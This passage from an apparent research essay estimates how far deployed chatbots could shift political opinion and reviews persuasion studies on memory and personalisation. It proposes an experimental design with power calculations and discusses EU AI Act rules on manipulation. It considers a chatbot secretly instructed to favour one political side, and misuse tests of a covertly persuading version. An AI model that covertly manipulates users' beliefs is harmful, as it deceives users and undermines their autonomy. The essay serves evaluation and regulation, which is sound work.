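A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise for conversations. Suppose it secretly instructs the chatbot to support one side whenever people ask about politics, and that 13% of a million voters do so, as in the British survey:

| | Campaign that advertises a chatbot | Chatbot that people already use |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
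| Share who talk about politics | 0.88% | 13% |
| Effect per conversation | 13 points | 13 points |
| Share that lasts five weeks | 38% | 38% |
| Extra supporters | 440 | 6,500 |

Both estimates are probably too high. The formula assumes that the people who talk to the chatbot are as persuadable as paid volunteers, but an advertisement about immigration may attract people who already agree with it or who want to argue. In the second case, the 13% use several companies' chatbots, and many of their questions will be about facts such as a party's policies or a candidate's record. If only a tenth of the conversations gave the chatbot a real chance to persuade, the chatbot would gain 650 supporters. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that somebody notices the bias and publicises it.

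Tailoring makes little difference to these totals. Personal information increased persuasion by about 5% in the large British experiments. The same relative increase would add about 22 supporters in the first case and 325 in the second. Doubling the share of people who talk to the chatbot would add 440 and 6,500. A campaign would therefore gain much more from a better invitation to chat than from reading its users' personalities, unless the profile also helped it find people willing to talk.

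*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about digital content in general. The most widely seen posts and videos often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. The number of minds a message changes therefore usually depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is.

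### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Better models can make each conversation more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 people. In August 2025, conversations raised support for the college fees policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (20.9), GPT-4.1 (19.0) and Grok 4 (18.8).

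The comparison on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the campaign advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the result from the 2025 study, where the advertisement had moved people by 9.7 points. After they adjusted for differences between the two samples, that estimate fell to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. That is a large adjustment for samples that differed only slightly, but the models would still have been more persuasive without it.

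The improvement may come partly from the amount of text. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025, compared with 281 in the second experiment of the earlier study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides experimental evidence that length matters. Unrestricted AI models wrote almost 300 words per message and were 4.1 points more persuasive than coached debaters. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words at a human typing speed, the advantage disappeared. A deployed chatbot's persuasiveness could therefore depend on how long its developer lets its answers be.

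Results from one model also may not apply to another. In the large British experiments, prompting models to supply information made them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models were slightly more persuasive with it. Developers regularly change the models behind their chatbots, so a test of an older model may be a poor guide to the current one.

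AI has also outperformed professional fundraisers at raising real money. In the last of the experiments with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a conversation about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had previously collected for the charity raised them by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to type their messages and may do better in person. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

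All these participants had agreed to take part, so the results change only the size of the effect in the population estimate, not the share of people who talk to the chatbot. If the effect is 1.5 times as large, as it was on college fees, the estimate gives 1.5 times as many supporters. In the estimate above, the share who talk to the chatbot is about 15 times as high for the company with an existing chatbot as for the campaign.

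### Memory and repeated use

Single sessions leave out something that could make deployed chatbots more influential. People may come to trust a chatbot they use every day, particularly if it remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who had conversations about their relationships on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots:

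- One remembered nothing from one day to the next.
- One received summaries of the person's previous conversations.
- One received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's background, psychology, life events and hobbies.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful as the week went on. Neither memory nor the questionnaire made a detectable difference to these increases. Some of the increase may come from the topics, which changed each day, but the result suggests that repeated contact matters more than personalisation.

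Personalisation at first made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. After the first conversation, the difference was about 0.35 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.41 for the questionnaire group. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise must have caused the difference in that group. By the fifth day, the gap for the questionnaire group had shrunk by roughly half. A one-session experiment could therefore underestimate how well personalisation works later, although there was no sign that it ever made people more inclined to take advice.

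Memory may have had other effects. At the end of the week, participants tried to think of alternative uses for a household item, with suggestions from the AI. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but not more of its impossible ones. They also disclosed slightly more personal information in their messages, with an average of 3.3 disclosures per conversation versus 3.0 without memory, and the number rose faster over the week. They didn't report being more open, so they may not have noticed. These results are tentative because the researchers tested many outcomes and didn't correct these results for the number of tests. If they are confirmed, a chatbot with memory could gradually collect the personal information that short chats with a plain assistant mostly lack.

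After five days, participants who used the memory chatbot or the plain one were also less comfortable than before asking friends and experts for advice. A long-term user might therefore hear fewer rival opinions. But every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that chatbot use caused the decline.

*Tailored to you* doesn't test persuasion, because the chatbot had no position to promote. It also doesn't test inferred personality, because Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues told the chatbot to use what people had stated and not to speculate further. They planned the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the tailoring effect in the British experiments.

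Repeated conversations could also add up. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone by a points, and a fraction q of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total then approaches

a / (1 − q)

In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, about 5 of the original 13 points remained after five weeks. If the effect fades at a steady rate, the share that remains from one week to the next, q, is about 0.83, and weekly conversations would build up to nearly six times the effect of one. This overestimates the buildup, because the chatbot will run out of new arguments and people who already agree can't move much further. An opposing source that people hear every week would also build up its own effect in the same way.

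Testing whether effects accumulate is difficult. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied partisan news and found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week. It also concluded that detecting an accumulated effect from several articles or videos would take an unrealistic number of participants.

### Do people argue with a chatbot?

People's beliefs about AI could change how they respond to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less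 and changed their minds more.

Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they think they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. The experiments manipulated what participants believed about their partner but not how much they argued, so they provide stronger evidence that the label mattered than that arguing less caused the extra persuasion. People may argue more once they discover how easily they can persuade some chatbots.

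Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no such difference in immediate effect when their chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some people and as a human to others. The 95% interval rules out a difference of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. Perhaps people defend their views on immigration whoever they are talking to, but don't bother to defend a preference for morning exercise against a machine. If so, the label would matter more for everyday advice than for politics.

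If Tomaino is right, experiments in which participants know they are talking to an AI are a good match for ChatGPT in this respect, since its users know this too. Those experiments would overstate the influence of AI accounts that pass as human, as the University of Zurich's accounts did on Reddit.

### Do experiments overstate or understate real influence?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention and then changing views they already hold. Simon expects these two obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it to spread conspiracy theories or to help people quit smoking. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion about present systems,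 but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models. If the models were as persuasive in the world as they are in experiments, their effects should be visible by now, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects but a much weaker one against small effects, because the 6,500 extra supporters per million estimated above would be a shift of 0.65 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

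The opposing argument is that experiments leave out what makes people influential in ordinary life. Volunteers meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a deployed one may have talked with someone for a year and helped them with their job, health and marriage. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cautions that its persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, while much real persuasion happens within existing relationships.

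The evidence for this case is still indirect. *Tailored to you* found that people felt increasingly close to the chatbot over five days, but feeling close to a chatbot is not the same as being persuaded by it, and five days is too short to show what happens over a year. The case for memory and personalisation is weaker still, because neither made people feel closer to the chatbot or more willing to take its advice.

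Simon's objection applies best to a campaign that has to find an audience, and much less to a company whose chatbot people already consult or to somebody who gains control of such a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that an attacker with that control could quickly reach many people who treat the system as an authority. The attacker would not have to start the conversations, but most of those people would be asking for help with something else, and no experiment has measured how far a chatbot could move their opinions while helping them.

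## How should an evaluation of a deployed chat system be designed?

The evaluation should test the chatbot as its developer ships it, with its real memory and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), on people who already use it. To find out whether personality profiles make the chatbot more persuasive, an experimenter can randomly assign these users to four versions of the chatbot that differ only in the profile it receives.

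### Four versions of one chatbot

| Version | What the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| No profile | Nothing beyond what the product normally has |
| Inferred profile | Big Five scores that a model assigned from the user's earlier chats |
| Questionnaire profile | Big Five scores from a questionnaire the user filled in |
| Someone else's profile | The inferred scores of another participant, picked at random |

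All participants fill in the personality questionnaire, whichever version of the chatbot they get, because answering dozens of questions about yourself may change how you talk to a chatbot. They do it several weeks beforehand so that the questions aren't fresh in their minds. A model also infers a profile for each participant, so the experimenter can report how well the inferred scores matched the questionnaire in this sample instead of relying on a correlation from another study.

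All versions being compared need profiles in the same format. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn survey scores into ordinary phrases, so that 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". If one version got phrases like this and another got bare numbers, the wording alone could affect the results.

Each comparison between versions answers its own question:

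| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Inferred profile − no profile | What the operator gains by adding profiles to the product |
| Inferred profile − someone else's profile | How much of the effect depends on having the right person's profile |
| Someone else's profile − no profile | The effect of having any profile, including instructions to use it and the cost of mismatches |
| Questionnaire profile − inferred profile | How much influence the chatbot loses by misreading people |

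Suppose people's final scores average 60.0 with no profile, 61.5 with someone else's and 62.0 with their own inferred profile. Only the last 0.5 points depend on the profile being about the right person. The other 1.5 also appear with a stranger's profile, perhaps because any description of a reader makes the chatbot write livelier text. An experimenter who compared only no profile with the person's own would wrongly attribute all 2 points to personality.

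The experiment with heartbeat measurements lacked this check. In the first session of *Tailored to you*, instructions to personalise changed people's reactions even without personal information.

The control profile should belong to a randomly chosen person, because the profile of someone with the opposite personality would exaggerate the benefit of the correct one. Replies tailored to a random profile can still irritate people, so it isn't a perfect placebo. A small extra group given the profile "average on every trait" would show how much of the result comes from that irritation.

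Memory stays on in all four versions because the product normally runs with it on. The no-profile chatbot may therefore already have a good deal of information about the user, and the experiment measures what a profile adds to that. A small effect could mean that information about personality is of little use, or that the memory already contained the useful information in the profile.

### Choosing a topic and a direction

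A chatbot that is just helping someone has no position to argue for, so researchers have to choose in advance which direction counts as persuasion.

One way is to have participants rate ten everyday decisions from 0 to 100, such as whether to pay more into a pension or get a flu vaccine. The researchers then pick one at random for each person to discuss with the chatbot, in their own words and at any time that week. People who discuss vaccines are the control group for those who discuss pensions, so the experiment measures the chatbot's total persuasive effect as well as the effect of tailoring. Before the experiment starts, the researchers run a pilot with the no-profile version to see what the chatbot usually recommends, and register that as the direction of persuasion. Inferring the direction from each conversation afterwards would be a mistake, because someone who is already changing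 their mind may lead the chatbot to agree.

Assigning a topic makes the conversation less natural, but if people chose their own topics, very few in any given week would discuss a decision the researchers had asked about. The researchers should also record what people do, such as whether they book the vaccine.

### A separate test of misuse

These four versions test the product's default behaviour, but not what the same chatbot could do for someone who wanted to exploit it. To test that, a separate group should talk with a version secretly instructed to argue for one side, as in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. Comparing it with the no-profile version shows how much more persuasive the instructions make the chatbot. If the chatbot also gets an inferred profile for half of this group, the experiment can show whether profiling helps someone who misuses it too.

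The report should present the two results as separate main findings, because neither can substitute for the other. It should also count how often the chatbot refused to argue, since refusals lower the average without making the remaining conversations less persuasive.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect to detect, in points, and s is the residual standard deviation, which is how much final scores vary after adjusting for starting scores. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, s is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15, and n is about 3,532/d².

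The table applies this to the gains the simple model predicted for profiles of different accuracy and to the effect of personal information in the large British experiments. The last column gives the number needed to rule out an effect of that size if the true effect is zero.

| Effect (points) | Where it comes from | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
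| 2 | Perfect profile | 880 | 960 |
| 0.89 | Profile from a chatbot that probes for personality | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| 0.43 | Personal information in the British experiments | 19,100 | 20,800 |
| 0.23 | Profile from short chats with a plain assistant | 64,500 | 70,400 |

These figures are for one comparison. Correcting for three comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% significance threshold by three, raises them by about a third. Some participants also drop out. In *Tailored to you*, almost 10% of those who completed the first session didn't finish the week, and Akbulut and colleagues had aimed for 380 people per group but ended up with about 330.

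They paid participants $20 an hour for five sessions and an intake survey, each lasting around 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus, or about $56 per person. At that rate, four groups of 880 would cost roughly $200,000, four groups of 4,500 about $1 million, and four groups of 64,500 more than $14 million.

One shortcut is to test the questionnaire profile first. In the simple model, the gain from an inferred profile equals the gain from a questionnaire profile multiplied by the correlation between them. Suppose the estimated effect of the questionnaire profile, with 4,500 people per group, is 0.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 0.8). If the inferred scores correlate with the questionnaire at 0.117, their effect is unlikely to be more than about 0.8 × 0.117 ≈ 0.1 points. This shortcut depends on the model being right, and it covers only personality. A profile that also included someone's opinions or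 job could have a larger effect.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

With 880 people per group, the margin of error for a difference is about plus or minus 1.4 points. If the true effect of tailoring is 0.23 points, the experiment will fail to detect it about 94% of the time. A developer could then honestly report finding no significant effect of profiles, even though one exists. If the experiment found a significant benefit, its estimate would have to be at least about 1.4 points, six times the true effect.

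Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is too small to matter. They choose a margin beforehand, say 1 point, and then test whether the data rule out effects above +1 and below −1. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. For example, if 4,500 people per group produce an estimate of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of about −0.3 to 0.7, the researchers can conclude that the effect is smaller than 1 point, but not that it is smaller than half a point, let alone zero.

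The choice of margin matters as much as the sample. With a margin of 5 points, nearly any chatbot would pass, since models without personal information moved opinion by only 8.5 points in the British experiments. A defensible margin is based on harm, specifically on how large a shift across all users would be tolerable. People will disagree about that, which is a good reason to publish the margin and the reasons for it before anyone sees the results.

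### Who can run the experiment?

Developers are best placed to run this evaluation because they control the system prompt, can randomly switch memory on or off for users who agree to take part, and have enough users to detect small effects. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU alone, so four groups of 64,500 would be about one in 600 of them. Randomising memory separately from the profile lets developers measure the effect of each with the same participants. Testing whether a profile helps more when memory is off takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

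Developers also have a stake in the result, so outsiders should be able to check it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may help from January 2027. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation gives vetted researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks, and other researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. But it is unclear whether any of this extends beyond search to ordinary chat, where most of the relevant conversations happen. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

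Even full access to chat logs wouldn't replace an experiment. People who leave memory on may already trust the chatbot more than people who switch it off, so a difference in persuasion between the groups might not be due to memory. Researchers would do better to request the results of any experiments in which the company has already varied memory at random.

Outsiders can also run a weaker version without the company's help. They could recruit ChatGPT users and pay a random half of them to switch memory off in their settings. Not everyone will comply, so the effect of memory on those who do is

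effect = difference in average outcome between the two halves ÷ difference in the share with memory off

If 80% of the paid half have memory off, compared with 10% of the others, a difference of 0.7 points between the halves implies an effect of 1 point. The experiment needs about twice as many people as one with perfect compliance. Researchers could test profiles in a similar way by having volunteers paste them into ChatGPT's custom instructions, but a volunteer might read the profile and notice that it describes somebody else.

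### Consent, debriefing and harm

People who know that a chatbot has a profile of them may react by, for example, resisting its advice or looking for signs of flattery. The University of Zurich's study on Reddit is a good example of why researchers shouldn't avoid this problem by keeping the whole experiment secret.

A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone in advance that the chatbot may have information about their personality, that this information may be inaccurate, and that some versions may try to influence them. The researchers withhold only which version each person gets. Suspicion is then about equal across the groups and largely cancels out of the comparisons, though it could still make the tailoring effect smaller than in ordinary use. Telling a small additional group exactly what information their chatbot has would show how much disclosure matters.

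Researchers then need to tell participants the truth. After Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, written information and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. In *Tailored to you*, the debriefing also went to people who dropped out partway, and participants could have their data permanently removed.

Debriefing conflicts with measuring whether an effect lasts. If the researchers wait a month to debrief participants, some may act on one-sided advice in the meantime, but debriefing them before the follow-up means that it also measures the effect of the debriefing. A delay is easier to defend for the four default versions because the chatbot is doing what it would have done anyway. Unless the topic is trivial, people who talked with the version told to persuade should be debriefed the same day, which means the experiment can't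 measure whether the effect of misuse lasts.

Giving the chatbot someone else's profile also creates a privacy risk. A detailed profile might lead it to mention that person's divorce, for example, so it should receive only the five personality scores.

The stakes should be low enough that nobody comes to real harm, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. For example, researchers can have the persuading version argue for one of two equally good charities, and leave out topics such as medication. They may also have to exclude people in a mental health crisis, but then they can't claim that the product is safe for those people.

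A pilot can catch some problems early. Before the main part of *Tailored to you*, the researchers ran a two-day trial with 119 people, found that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and changed its instructions. That was right for a study of relationship advice. But if the instructions are changed in a test of a deployed product, participants no longer use the same system as the public. The developer would have to fix the product itself and test the new version.

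### What EU law asks for

Two sets of EU rules are relevant to manipulation by chatbots. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to meet the Act's separate obligations for AI models.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely (Paul, Weiss, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*).

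The Commission's non-binding guidelines on these bans leave a lot of room for persuasion. They allow "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper (2025) summarises as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, personalised advertising is also "not inherently manipulative", provided it doesn't use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities.

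Lawyers disagree about what intent the guidelines require. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets them as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, while DLA Piper interprets them as requiring no human intent to deceive. Intending harm isn't quite the same as intending to deceive, but the Act's wording, "the objective, or the effect", makes it hard to see why a developer would be exempt just because nobody intended harm.

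Personality fits awkwardly into these categories, because an anxious temperament isn't a listed vulnerability, although a diagnosed anxiety disorder might count as a disability. Cohen (2023) criticised the original proposal for protecting vulnerable groups when the new danger was AI that finds weak points in how an individual makes decisions. The final Act partly meets this objection, because its ban on manipulative techniques protects everyone.

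The European Commission's Code of Practice is more relevant to persuasion tests. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess if they sign. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules.

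The chapter asks for much of what a good experiment needs. Evaluations must have internal and external validity, and the glossary mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show internal validity. Developers should match both the expected use of the model and the efforts of a capable misuser, which amounts to asking for a default test and a misuse test. They must also keep monitoring the model in their own products after release and give outside evaluators access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

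But the chapter lists studies with human participants as only one example of an acceptable method, and it sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be. Each developer defines and justifies its own risk tiers. The chapter also describes at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, which would barely cover a one-month follow-up.

The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By late November, the Commission was also questioning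 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The 2026 amendments postponed some of the Act's other rules but left the bans on manipulation in force.

### Could existing tests show compliance?

These experiments alone couldn't establish whether a chatbot complies with Article 5. Google DeepMind's experiments count manipulative tactics and measure changes in behaviour, which provides evidence about two parts of the ban, but by design they don't measure significant harm. A high uplift wouldn't prove a breach, since honest arguments can also be very persuasive. A chatbot could also do serious harm to a few people without moving the average, so an average uplift of zero wouldn't prove compliance. The four-version experiment has the same limits. A regulator would also need complaints, incident reports and conversations from the people affected.

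Existing tests are more useful for the Code. The human experiments on Gemini 3 Pro provide the kind of evidence about misuse that the Code requires, and Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns address the risks to large populations that it covers. But neither isolates the effect of personalised targeting, which the Code names, or tests a chatbot with months of memory about its user. Testing whether a chatbot is more persuasive with the user's own profile than with someone else's would provide some of the missing evidence.

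The experiment must also be legal. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An EU trial of a deliberately manipulative chatbot on a harmful topic could therefore fall under the Act's ban, even if the trial was meant to check compliance with it.

### What a report should state

The standard wording in the guidelines for AI trials is a good start. For a claim about persuasion and personality, readers need these details:

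- **The product:** the model version, system prompt, memory setting and test dates, and any change during the test.
- **The goal:** whether the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and how often it refused.
- **The profile:** what it contained, where it came from and how well it matched a questionnaire in this sample.
- **The comparison:** what the other group received, and whether anyone got a stranger's profile.
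- **The people:** how they were recruited, what they knew beforehand and how many left each group.
- **The outcome:** the question or action, the direction chosen in advance and the time since the conversation.
- **The result:** the effect in points with its interval, the residual standard deviation and the equivalence margin.
- **The reach:** how many real users have conversations like the ones in the test, or a plain admission that nobody knows.
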